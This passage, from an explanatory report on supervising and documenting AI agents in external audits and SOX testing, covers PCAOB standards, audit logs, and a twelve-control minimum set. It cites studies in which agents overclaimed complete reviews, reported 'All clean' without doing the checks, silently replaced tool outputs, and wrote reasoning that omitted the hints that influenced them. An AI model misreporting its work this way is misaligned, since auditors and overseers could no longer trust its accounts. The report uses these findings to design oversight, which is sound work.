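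The firms reply that juniors can learn by reviewing. In Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant*, KPMG partner Mackenzie says the firm no longer hires graduates to create workpapers. It looks for people who can understand a workpaper's findings with AI's help, and Mackenzie still expects audit knowledge to be "gold". The argument has some merit, because a junior might spend a week copying invoice numbers and learn little after the first day, while an agent could supply dozens of varied workpapers to review in the same time.

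But a junior can learn from an error only after someone recognises it. The online participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment were good at spotting wrong digits but poor at spotting errors that can be recognised only by understanding the rules. New auditors who review finished workpapers but have never gathered the evidence themselves may have the same weakness. Reading a completed match also gives them little practice in deciding where to look for evidence and when to stop.

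As a practical compromise, juniors could redo the random sample of 25 or 60 items by hand before seeing the agent's answers. This gives them practice at the test and lets the firm measure the agent's error rate. A senior can then go through every disagreement with them, including those where the agent was right. A senior still needs to check the juniors' part of the sample, because their mistakes would otherwise distort the result. After a year, the firm could give the same workpapers with planted errors to juniors who had done this and to juniors who had only reviewed the agent's work, and compare how many errors each group found.

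## What the record of an agent's work must show

A person can redo an agent's test only if the file identifies the items the agent tested and the documents it used. Auditors already have to keep such records for work done by people. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard on audit documentation, has no separate rules for AI, so an agent's workpapers must meet the same requirements as a junior auditor's.

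### The experienced auditor's test

The file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand the procedures, their timing and extent, the evidence and the conclusions. It must also show who performed the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. That definition doesn't include knowledge of the firm's AI tools, so a workpaper that only people who have operated the agent can follow doesn't meet the standard.

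The file must also show that the work was done. When the PCAOB wrote the standard, it explained that a completed and initialled step in an audit programme still needs proper documentation. A "complete" status from an agent is no better evidence than an initial. If doubts arise after the file closes, the auditor needs persuasive other evidence that the work was done; an oral explanation alone isn't enough. Asking the agent would help even less, since by then it may run on a different model and have no memory of the job.

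For a sample, the file must identify each item tested, for example by invoice number. An auditor who tests every item over a certain amount may describe only the population and the amount. This is risky with an agent, which may skip items without reporting it, so the firm should keep a result for every item.

The file must include any information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue. Suppose an agent finds an email in which a large customer disputes an invoice, then finds a payment and drops the email from its draft. The standard doesn't settle whether the auditor has "identified" something that only the agent read. The safe course is to have the agent list contrary evidence and a person decide what it means.

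AS 1215 binds external auditors, not management's SOX testers. But an external auditor can use the testers' work only if the auditor can follow it, so the testers have a practical reason to meet the same standard.

### Seven years to keep it, 14 days to assemble it

The auditor must keep the file for at least seven years from the report release date, when the auditor allows the company to issue its accounts with the audit report. The PCAOB (2024) cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days after that date to 14. According to the text of AS 1215, the change applies in two stages:

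- Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024 must meet the deadline for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.
- All other registered firms must meet it for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

For companies that use the calendar year, the larger audit firms first faced the 14-day deadline on 2025 audits, and the smaller ones will face it on 2026 audits. The effective date Fieldguide gives, 15 December 2026, is for other amendments to the standard, which the PCAOB postponed together with its new quality control standard.

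After the 14-day deadline for assembling the audit file, auditors may add documents but not delete any. Each addition needs a date, a reason and the preparer's name. The 14 days are only for assembling the file, because the team must finish its procedures and reviews before the report goes out. The agent's record should therefore be saved while the agent works. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the log of an October test will be gone before anyone assembles the file in February.

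### The log, the workpaper and the evidence of review

People often use "audit trail" to mean any of three records: the system log written by the software that runs the agent, the workpaper usually drafted by the agent, or the evidence of review from the person who checked the work.

| | System log | Workpaper | Evidence of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identity, model and configuration versions, run number | Name, version and run number; employee who started the run | Exact version of the workpaper reviewed |
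| Instructions | Full prompts and later changes | The procedure in a sentence or two | Who approved the plan |
| Data | File versions, queries, extraction times, rows returned | Source, period, population and agreement with the ledger | Data checks the reviewer examined |
| Tool calls | Every call, with its parameters and output | Only what the reader needs, such as where the agent searched | Sources opened and items redone |
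| Source links | File and location behind each value | A link for each result | Links the reviewer followed |
| Exceptions | Time and trigger | The difference, explanation and effect | Decision and reason |
| Overrides | Old value, new value, account used | Original and final results | Who changed the result, and why |
| Approver | Account and time | Name and date | Name, date and what the approval covers |

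The standard requires the file to identify who performed the work. For an agent's test, the firm should name both the agent and the employee who started the run. If the file named only the employee, a reader would assume that a person had compared the documents.

AS 1215 requires less evidence of review than the last column contains: only the reviewer's name and the date, which would be the same for a careful review and a careless one. A record of the sources the reviewer opened shows whether they could have noticed a wrong document, though it can't prove that they read it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that a human override needs a traceable origin. Otherwise, an inspector can't tell whether a reviewer corrected the agent or suppressed its finding.

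### A specimen entry

This entry covers one of the manufacturer's invoices. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Invoice 20817, $48,200, from the year-end list of 4,000 unpaid invoices |
| Procedure | Match to a later payment and to a shipment before year-end |
| Agent and run | Receivables agent 3.2, run 7714, started by H. Brandt; completed 4 February, 10:42 |
| Instructions | Approved prompt RT-14 |
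| Data | Invoice list extracted 2 February, 08:15; January bank statement received directly from the bank 3 February, 09:10 |
| Result | Deposit of $47,000 on 14 January, $1,200 less than the invoice |
| Source links | Bank statement, page 37, line 12; invoice, page 1; shipping record, 19 December; credit note, 9 January |
| Exception | The credit note allows $1,200 for goods that arrived damaged in December. Agent's proposal: "Settled in full, no misstatement" |
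| Override | Changed to "Misstatement of $1,200": the damage occurred before year-end, so the customer owed less on 31 December |
| Review | T. Moss opened the bank statement and credit note; approved version 2 on 5 February, 14:05 |

An experienced auditor could check this result in a few minutes without reading the prompt. The entry also keeps the agent's original proposal, so if the team finds the same mistake in other entries, it can search for every item where the agent treated a credit note as settlement.

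### Why the workpaper needs a log behind it

A workpaper that an agent drafted is the agent's own account of its work. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, places an agent's stated reasoning and confidence lowest in its ranking of evidence. It calls them "management representation", the auditor's term for a statement from the client's managers, which an auditor must obtain but can't rely on alone.

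In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models folders of documents or code to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the log. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The test was lenient, because a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened.

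In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

Smyth and colleagues did not test audit tasks, and they deliberately used large folders with scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The exact rates may therefore not apply to workpapers. But audit folders often have the same features, and the remedy takes little effort. If a workpaper lists 12 sets of board minutes as read and the log shows only nine, software can hold the workpaper until someone resolves the difference.

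The log must also cover any helper agents. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of the review, the agents opened more files, but at least 83% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The log must also record what each tool returned, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell when a model has replaced a returned value with its own. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. The models often replaced a wrong value without calling the calculator again. Even if the correction is right, the figure in a workpaper would no longer match the calculation cited for it.

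The workpaper should also state what the agent established and what remains to be done, as in "57 invoices matched to bank deposits, three open." A reviewer can't learn either from "Receivables tested." *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same fault in an agent that reported "All clean" when the log showed only that a run had finished.

### Whether to believe the agent's written reasoning

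Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation ready for the audit file. Researchers test whether it is accurate by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions and found that they acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the overall rate was 53.9%.

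An audit prompt can easily contain a hint about the expected result, such as "we expect no exceptions" or a clean workpaper from last year. The agent could then pass a doubtful item and give only dates and amounts as its reasons.

Young also found that the reasoning text acknowledged a hint about 87.5% of the time, while the final answer did so only about 28.6% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because answers are shorter. But the explanation in a workpaper is more like the final answer, so it may well leave out what influenced the agent.

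*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more favorable research from 2025, in which a model's reasoning tended to be accurate when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's notes on a long reconciliation may therefore be more informative than its explanation of a single yes-or-no decision. The percentages also depend on how cases are classified, and Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

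Reviewers can still use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look. If an agent writes "bank statement not found, using cash report", the reviewer knows what to check. But the absence of such a warning is not evidence that the agent used the right document.

### How much of the run to keep

Some people want firms to keep prompts and all intermediate steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. None of the trading-agent studies they classified recorded everything needed to do this.

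Reconstruction matters most when a faulty prompt or model version has affected many workpapers and the firm has to find them all.

Others argue that the evidence and the conclusion are enough. An auditor who can see the invoice and the deposit can judge the match without knowing how the agent found them, and nobody expects a junior auditor to record every folder they opened. Keeping the prompt also doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the result. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 4,700 reruns of finance agents on identical inputs, in which the most advanced models were only 50% to 96% repeatable. Some smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.

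Important steps can also be hard to find in a long log. In one test that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. An inspector reading thousands of lines without a guide would probably struggle too. Fieldguide advises firms to walk inspectors through the procedure and the decisions behind it instead of handing over a tool log. But in another article, Fieldguide asks whether the file will show which prompts the team used and which documents the model read. AB magazine, from the accountancy body ACCA, takes a middle position, saying the file should explain how the team used AI, what information the AI considered, what it produced and how the team reviewed it.

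The log is worth keeping even when an agent's runs vary, because if nobody can repeat a run, the log is the only record of what happened in it. Auditors don't need to replay the agent, because they can redo the test from the source documents. Long logs belong outside the workpaper, which can stay short and give a run number that leads to the relevant part of the log.

Confidentiality is difficult to protect because logs can contain sensitive material. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redaction, retention limits or summaries. A firm can also reduce the problem by logging a reference to a fixed copy of each client document instead of copying its text at every step.

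A sensible minimum is to keep the agent's instructions, versions, tool calls and outputs for the same seven years as the workpaper. The reasoning text is less valuable, so a firm might keep it for a shorter time, but it has to decide that with legal advice before the file closes. According to a footnote to AS 1215, the SEC also requires auditors to keep records such as memoranda, correspondence and email. Some prompts and intermediate outputs may fall under that rule.

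### Showing that the agent had the right data

A perfect log of a test on half the invoices is still a record of half a test. To show that the data were complete and accurate, the team has to follow them from the client's system to the results. For the receivables, this takes four comparisons:

1. **Ledger to export.** A person records which report they ran, with what filters and at what time, and agrees the export with the ledger: 4,000 invoices, $40 million.
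2. **Export to agent's file.** Software compares the hashes of the two files to confirm that nothing changed on the way.
3. **File to loaded data.** The log shows how many rows the agent's tool returned and their total. If it shows 3,500 invoices and $36 million, the tool cut the file short.
4. **Loaded data to results.** Every invoice has one result, even if that result is "could not perform".

These totals can agree even if some lines are wrong, because the amounts for two invoices could be swapped. The tester therefore compares some lines with the original invoices. Comparing totals also can't detect a debt missing from the ledger, so the team still needs its separate completeness test.

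A user list has no dollar total to check, so the tester can compare its number of accounts with the system's own count at the same moment. The tester can then pick a few accounts from another source, such as a list of this month's new employees, and check that they appear in the user list. The extraction time matters because an account that IT closed at 17:00 still appears as open in a list extracted at 16:00.

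An agent that writes its own query can get it wrong. For example, a query for accounts created since 1 January would omit most of the manufacturer's staff. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that when a tool accepted a wrong parameter, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the correct value. An approved query with fixed filters is safer, and the log should preserve its exact text.

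A new PCAOB requirement covers outside documents supplied by the client, such as a PDF of a bank statement. In *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), published in the Federal Register, the SEC said it understood the rule to allow a risk-based approach, although audit firms had feared they would have to test every such document. The SEC also accepted that the source record used for the comparison may be electronic. A team whose agent reads 4,000 PDFs can therefore concentrate on the riskier ones, provided the team documents in the audit file how it chose them.

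### What a link to the source page does

A source link takes the reviewer from a result to the place in the document that supports it. Wolters Kluwer's *How agent assisted steps stay under auditor control* (2026), a software vendor's description of its approach, lists what the reviewer should see: the document, the extracted value, its location in the file and any transformation applied. A transformation might be a conversion from euros to dollars.

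A link to the source mainly saves the reviewer time. Suppose finding a deposit in a 200-page bank statement takes four minutes without a link and half a minute with one. Checking 60 deposits then takes 30 minutes instead of four hours, so the reviewer is much more likely to do it. The reviewer can also see at once from the link if the agent used the client's own cash report instead of the bank statement.

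Internal Auditor magazine warns that AI can invent sources, page numbers and links, and advises readers to open the links. The software should therefore create each link from the record of which file the agent read, instead of letting the model write it. It can also check that the amount appears on the cited page. That check will catch an invented page number, but it won't show whether the payment belongs to the cited invoice.

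Each link should lead to a fixed copy of the document as the agent read it, and the firm must be able to open that copy for as long as it keeps the file. A link to a live client folder may open a different document next year or stop working.

When an agent reports that something doesn't exist, it can't link to a document that proves it, so the record must show what the agent searched. If it found no payment for an invoice, the reviewer needs to know which bank accounts it searched, for what dates, and under which customer names and amounts. A search that ended on 15 January would miss a payment made on 20 January.

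## Whether existing auditing rules already set a minimum

The PCAOB's AS 1215 applies to an agent's workpapers even though it never mentions AI. Some people think the PCAOB's other standards also apply to agents, so no new list of controls is needed. In their view, whoever uses an agent must still supervise the work, gather enough evidence and take responsibility for the opinion. Others reply that the standards assume people perform the procedures, so firms have to guess how inspectors will apply them to agents. This second group expects clearer rules to improve audits and encourage firms to use better tools.

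Firms act on the first view. According to CalCPA, California's society of CPAs, audit firms largely believe that existing standards don't prevent them from using AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. The PCAOB also offers no safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect a firm from criticism if it followed them.

### Is an agent staff or a tool?

The PCAOB's *AS 1201* sets supervision requirements for the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, and for anyone who helps the partner supervise. Most of these requirements make sense for an agent.

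| What supervisors must do | With a junior auditor | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the objectives, the procedures and anything that could affect them | A briefing | The prompt and the files supplied |
| Direct the person to raise significant issues | The junior asks a senior | Fixed rules stop the agent, since it may not stop by itself |
| Review whether the work was done, met its objectives and supports the conclusion | Read the workpaper and ask questions | Check the log and redo a sample |
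| Consider the person's knowledge, skill and ability | Qualifications and past work | Test results for this procedure and version |

AS 1201 does not clearly apply to an agent. The PCAOB's planning standard, *AS 2101*, defines the engagement team as partners, accountants, other professional staff and specialists whom the firm employs. An agent is none of these, so it is probably a tool, and the partner supervises the employee who started it.

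Taken literally, that reading leaves a gap. If a first-year junior starts the receivables agent, which tests 4,000 invoices overnight, the partner could brief the junior, consider the junior's ability and review the workpaper without anyone finding out whether the agent can do the test.

Treating the agent as staff causes different problems. The agents in Huang and colleagues' test passed more than half of their attempts at cash workpapers but almost none at receivables, whereas a partner can reasonably expect a junior who did well on cash to manage receivables after a briefing. AS 1201 also makes team members responsible for raising their concerns about significant issues, and nobody can discipline an agent for failing to do so.

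The rules for specialists, such as a valuer on the firm's staff, are a better model, although they also refer to people. The auditor and the specialist have to document what the specialist will do and who will test the data. The auditor must also know enough about the subject to decide whether the specialist's procedures meet the audit's objectives. A firm could apply both requirements to its agents, in which case an auditor who can't explain how an agent selects evidence should not rely on its selection.

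The safest course is to treat the agent as a tool when assigning responsibility, but to supervise it like a junior with very uneven abilities. Supervision also has to reflect the risk of material misstatement, so revenue would need closer attention than office equipment even if the agent were equally accurate on both.

### What a clean result proves

Recent amendments to AS 1105 and to AS 2301, the standard on responding to risks, cover "technology-assisted analysis" of electronic information. They first apply to calendar-year companies in their 2026 audits (Federal Register, 2024). CalCPA notes that the amendments don't specifically address AI or a firm's governance of its tools, but an agent that tests electronic records is presumably still doing technology-assisted analysis.

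Auditors must investigate the items the analysis identifies and determine whether they indicate misstatements or control deficiencies. They must also assess the rest of the population. MindBridge, which sells software that scores transactions for risk, told the PCAOB in 2026 that these requirements are hard to apply when every item gets a score. If the manufacturer's 4,000 invoices have scores from 0 to 100, the auditor has to choose the cutoff for investigation. An auditor who already knows that a cutoff of 70 leaves 300 invoices to investigate and a cutoff of 90 leaves 60 may choose 90 to save work.

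MindBridge wants guidance requiring auditors to set the cutoff before they see the results, link it to the assessed risks and document it. Firms can adopt this rule now with almost no extra work.

A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose the auditor investigates the 60 highest-scoring invoices and finds no errors. According to MindBridge, the PCAOB said when it adopted the amendments that circumstances vary too much for it to specify when a clean result from a whole population would be enough evidence. That is reasonable, because a clean result means little if the tool misses most errors. But it leaves the auditor without guidance on the other 3,940 invoices.

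The auditor could test a random sample of them. As with the earlier samples, even if all 60 invoices tested were correct, the error rate could still be nearly 5%, or about 190 invoices here. The average invoice is $10,000, so if those debts didn't exist, the misstatement would be about $1.9 million. That is just under the $2 million materiality for the whole company and leaves almost no room for errors elsewhere. The auditor would need a larger sample, evidence from other procedures, or tests showing that the agent reliably gives high scores to errors of this kind.

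PCAOB inspectors already apply the existing rules to AI. CalCPA reports that recent inspections found deficiencies in journal-entry testing where firms had used AI to find unusual entries. The firms hadn't documented how they calibrated the software, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms. CalCPA says missing documentation is a deficiency even if the software's output was correct. The findings are good evidence that inspectors can enforce the current standards when firms use AI, but firms would rather learn what inspectors expect before an inspection.

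### Quality control from 15 December 2026

One faulty agent can affect hundreds of audits, and the standards for individual engagements are poorly suited to that problem. QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality control standard, covers the whole firm. It requires firms to address risks to audit quality and to evaluate their quality control system every year. An unreliable agent is one such risk, and a firm could respond to it with certification, access limits and review.

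The SEC approved QC 1000 in September 2024 with an effective date of 15 December 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). The PCAOB later postponed that date by a year and then amended the standard. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November 2026.

Four of the changes that the PCAOB (2026) announced in September matter for agents:

- **Compensating safeguards.** When a firm decides whether its system is deficient, it can take into account other responses to the same risk. It could therefore argue that thorough human review makes up for limited testing of an agent, provided it has measured how many errors reviewers catch.
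- **Similar errors elsewhere.** After finding a deficiency in one audit, a firm has to consider whether other audits have it only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. An agent that accepts the client's own cash report would usually meet that condition. To find the other audits, the firm needs to know which ones used the same version.
- **Outside oversight.** Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies no longer have to appoint an independent person to evaluate the firm's judgements about its own quality control. Auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce had strongly objected to the requirement, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports. Such a person might have challenged a firm that decided its agents needed little review.
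- **Shorter retention.** Firms must keep quality control documents for five years instead of seven, while audit files still last seven. A firm that files an agent's test results only with its quality control documents could delete them two years before the workpapers that depend on them. It should keep both for seven years.

### When the external auditor can rely on management's agent

AS 2201 requires external auditors to assess the competence and objectivity of the "persons" who performed a company's own control tests before using that work. The PCAOB defines competence as the knowledge and understanding to perform the task ably, and objectivity as the ability to perform it impartially and with intellectual honesty. If either is low, the auditor should not use the work.

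The auditor can assess the people who chose the agent, wrote its prompt and accepted its results, although nobody can sensibly assess the agent's own intellectual honesty. The auditor also needs evidence about the agent itself, because a competent team can use a poor tool.

| | Human tester | Team using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training, experience and quality of past work | The same, plus the agent's results on cases with known answers |
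| Objectivity | Whom the tester reports to; whether the tester performs the control | The same, plus who can change the agent's prompt, thresholds, data and results |

Suppose the manufacturer's head of accounting, who performs the quarterly access review, can also edit the prompt of the agent that tests the review. The head of accounting could tell the agent to ignore late removals. The auditor should then rate the test's objectivity as low and not use the test, even if the agent is very accurate. If only internal audit can change the prompt, objectivity may be high, but the auditor still needs evidence that the agent works.

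How much testing the auditor does also depends on the control's risk. Repeating a few of the agent's tests may be enough for a control over access to a system that only produces reports, but the auditor would probably independently test a control over who can post entries in the ledger. If the auditor uses another agent for this, it should not run on the same model as management's agent.

AS 2201 may also allow the auditor to rely on the agent as a control. The company-wide controls it lists include those that monitor other controls, such as the work of internal audit. When such controls operate effectively, the auditor may be able to test other controls less. An agent that checks every access review for management could qualify, and the auditor would then test the agent and the IT general controls around it. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether an agent counts as one of the "persons"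 whose work the standard allows auditors to use. But under the standard, some monitoring controls aren't precise enough to address a risk of misstatement on their own.

CPA Practice Advisor's *5 Questions to Ask Before Your SOX Team Adopts AI Agents* advises SOX teams to involve the external auditor early. The team tests five to ten controls with the agent, runs one pilot in parallel with the usual tests, and lets the auditor compare the two files. The article also recommends starting with controls the auditor knows well, which makes the comparison easier. But an agent could pass such a small, familiar set and still make many errors on harder controls, so the team should plant some faults, including missing evidence, before asking the auditor to rely on the agent's work.

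External auditors have probably had little practice at these decisions, because most SOX, internal control and internal audit functions are still in the early stages of using AI, according to KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026). In a 2026 comment, the Institute of Internal Auditors urged the PCAOB to take a clear and consistent position on the relationship between internal and external audit. Agents make such a position more useful, because the current test doesn't cover how to assess work that a person accepted but didn't perform.

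### Who is liable when an agent errs

The existing rules are clearest on responsibility. Under AS 1201, the engagement partner keeps primary responsibility even when others help with supervision. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the report. The partner can't transfer that duty to an AI agent or to the employee who ran it.

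The partner can face consequences without having intended any harm. In August 2024 the SEC approved a PCAOB rule on auditor negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*.

The standard of reasonable care is much less clear for work done by an agent. A partner who let an agent complete the receivables workpaper with only a quick review would have a weak defence, because agents usually fail this task in published tests. The defence would be stronger if the firm had tested the agent thoroughly, a person had redone a sample of its work, and the error was rare. In either case, without an explicit minimum, the partner would have to justify the precautions after the audit had failed. Complying with a minimum would help show reasonable care, though it wouldn't excuse an opinion that lacked sufficient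 evidence.

Management is responsible for its certification of the controls, whether a person or an agent tested them. An external auditor who relies on those tests is still responsible for the audit opinion. A software vendor may owe its customer compensation, depending on the contract, but the customer would still have to answer to regulators and investors.

### The PCAOB's path since 2024

The PCAOB has studied AI in audits for several years without writing a standard for it. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024), based on talks with mostly larger firms, described the use of generative AI in audits and financial reporting as being in its early stages. Some firms let staff use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB asked big firms how they're using generative AI*. Firms now use agents that test records and fill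 in workpapers, so the 2024 findings are mainly of historical interest.

Board members discussed AI with the PCAOB's advisory group on standards and emerging issues on 5 November 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025). George Botic, then acting chair, said in a speech that the PCAOB could not take a wait-and-see approach. In the speech, which the PCAOB published as *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, he preferred "human-in-the-lead" to "human-in-the-loop" and worried that AI could weaken auditors' critical thinking and scepticism.

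Christina Ho, another board member, was more worried about the effect of unclear rules. In the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), she warned that firms might return to less effective manual methods because those were more familiar for compliance. She wanted principles-based guidance on model validation, documentation and quality control, as well as training for inspectors and clear criteria for them to judge AI procedures. Both speakers gave personal views, not the board's position.

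The PCAOB's leadership changed in early 2026. The new leaders dropped nearly all the pending rule-writing projects and kept only the one on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The PCAOB asked for public comment on its strategic priorities in March and on its standard-setting agenda in June. It also set up a process for firms to consult it, meant to give them more timely and consistent guidance (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). The process could help a firm that uses an unusual AI agent, but other firms will benefit only if the PCAOB publishes its answers.

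In November 2026, technology was still a research project at the PCAOB. The board's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* says that research projects may lead to a new standard, staff guidance or more research. Staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and auditors, a term that seems to mean AI in general. The agenda gives no date for this guidance, so firms may well finish their 2026 audits without it.

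The AICPA acted sooner, issuing a practice aid in October 2026 on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it in their work. The aid advises auditors to determine early in an engagement how much the company relies on AI, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

### Would an explicit minimum help?

MindBridge says that firms run AI procedures and then repeat the old manual ones, because they don't know whether the AI work alone will satisfy an inspector. It also says that firms performing substantially identical procedures get different inspection results. MindBridge would benefit if firms relied more on its software, and its letter names no firms as examples. But MindBridge points to surveys that the PCAOB cited in 2024, which found that uncertainty about regulators had made firms cautious about advanced analytic tools.

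Those surveys predate today's agents. CPA Practice Advisor reports that every major firm is now building AI testing tools, so unclear rules haven't stopped development. They probably have more effect on how much firms rely on the tools' results. Some duplication is valuable because a firm needs parallel runs to learn what its agent misses. It becomes wasteful when the firm already has that evidence and continues the runs only to satisfy inspectors.

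Few who want more clarity are asking for a fixed list of controls. MindBridge wants the PCAOB to review how its rules on supervision, documentation and quality control apply when AI systems perform procedures. CalCPA reports that major firms have stressed that action is needed and that stakeholders want clear, principles-based guidance. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, treats the issue as less urgent. In its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026), it recommended continued research on technology and gave priority to projects on fraud, illegal acts, auditor independence and going concern.

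A badly written minimum could discourage firms from using helpful tools. CalCPA reports that a board member warned that inspectors might demand that firms "turn over every rock" when documenting AI models. Justifying an agent's test to inspectors could then cost more than sampling by hand.

There is little evidence of what investors want. A survey described in the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) found that 68% of institutional investors made extensive or moderate use of AI in their research and decisions. The survey did not cover auditors' use of AI, and investors who use AI to summarise an earnings call may still want a person to check the company's receivables.

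The UK combines binding general standards with voluntary guidance on AI. Kingsley Napley explains that firms and engagement partners remain fully responsible for audit quality however autonomous a tool becomes. The FRC's guidance suggests how to meet that responsibility. The PCAOB will probably seek closer alignment with the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030*. That alone won't settle how to supervise an agent. MindBridge says neither the PCAOB nor its international counterparts have fully worked through these questions.

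The existing standards set a minimum for the audit as a whole by requiring someone to take responsibility, supervise the work and obtain enough evidence. But AS 1201 doesn't specify how many test cases an agent must pass before a firm uses it, or who must approve a new prompt. A short, explicit minimum for such controls would be useful, and would fit best under quality control. The PCAOB already plans to focus its inspections more on firms' quality control systems. An inspector could then examine the tests of each agent version once, at the firm, and use individual audits to check that teams followed the conditions for its use.

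## A minimum control set mapped to the risks, worked through one engagement

The table below combines the four approaches into one list of twelve controls. The list is not an official standard, and no regulator has adopted it. A firm could follow it and still fail to meet the auditing standards on a particular audit.

The list addresses ten risks. Wrong or incomplete work, over-reliance by people and non-compliant method come mainly from the FRC's scheme. Uncontrolled change and missing documentation come from COSO's. Action outside authority, disclosure of client data and manipulated input are the main concerns of security specialists who treat the agent as a user. Weak evidence and loss of independence come from the research on independent checking. Loss of independence here means either that an auditor is no longer legally independent or that a checker shares faults with the system it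 checks.

| Control | Main risks | Prevents or detects | Who operates it | What proves it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner and inventory | Loss of independence | Prevents | Engagement manager | The inventory agrees with the agents actually running |
| Certification by use | Wrong or incomplete work; non-compliant method | Prevents | Central technology and methodology teams | Results on cases with known answers, dated before first use |
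| Access limited to the engagement | Disclosure of client data | Prevents | IT security | A failed attempt to open a dummy client's file |
| Permitted-action list | Action outside authority; loss of independence | Prevents | IT security, with the partner's approval | Refused attempts to send, sign or post |
| Untrusted-input handling | Manipulated input | Both | Developer or vendor; the audit team follows up alerts | Planted instructions that raised an alert and changed nothing |
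| Evidence rules with source links | Weak evidence | Both | The manager sets the rule; software applies it | Rejection of a planted client document |
| "Could not perform" result | Wrong or incomplete work | Prevents | Template designer; a senior resolves each case | Trial runs with a file removed end in this result |
| Approval gates | Action outside authority | Prevents | Named senior or manager | A dated decision on one exact version |
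| Re-performance of a sample | Over-reliance by people; wrong or incomplete work | Detects | A tester who has not seen the agent's answers | The tester's answers, saved before the comparison |
| Retained log | Missing documentation | Detects | Gateway software; records staff | An outsider can reconstruct a randomly chosen item |
| Fixed versions with retesting | Uncontrolled change | Both | Certification team | The version in the log matches the certified one |
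| Stop and manual fallback | Action outside authority; incomplete work | Neither; it limits the damage | Manager; IT security | A timed drill, and a procedure finished by hand |

A SOX team can use the same table with its own people in the fourth column. The last control is neither preventive nor detective, which is why COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) also asks companies for corrective controls.

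No control in the table detects a method that doesn't comply with the standards. If the firm's manual allows weak evidence, the agent, the reviewer and the person who redoes the sample will all accept it. The firm has to catch the problem at certification, by having someone check the method against the standards, or later in its ordinary inspections of finished audits.

### Setting up the engagement

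The engagement is an invented audit of the manufacturer from the earlier examples, with the same invoices and materiality. The company is large enough to need an auditor's report on its controls, so the audit team tests both the receivables and the quarterly access review, using an agent for each.

The manager owns both agents and fills in the inventory. *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) gives a good template for companies that use agents in their own accounting. The template covers the agent's task, the accounts and assertions it touches, what it can read and write, and the one person who owns its output. Many companies probably don't have such an inventory yet. Fulmore cites a KPMG survey of 1,013 finance leaders in which 75% reported active use of AI in finance, but only 42% called their organisations fully ready for outside assurance.

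The manager adds the model and vendor to each entry and finds that the manufacturer's invoice-matching agent runs on the same model family as the audit firm's receivables agent. The team therefore decides to have a person redo the receivables sample rather than another agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander note, however, that people and agents may still find the same items difficult.

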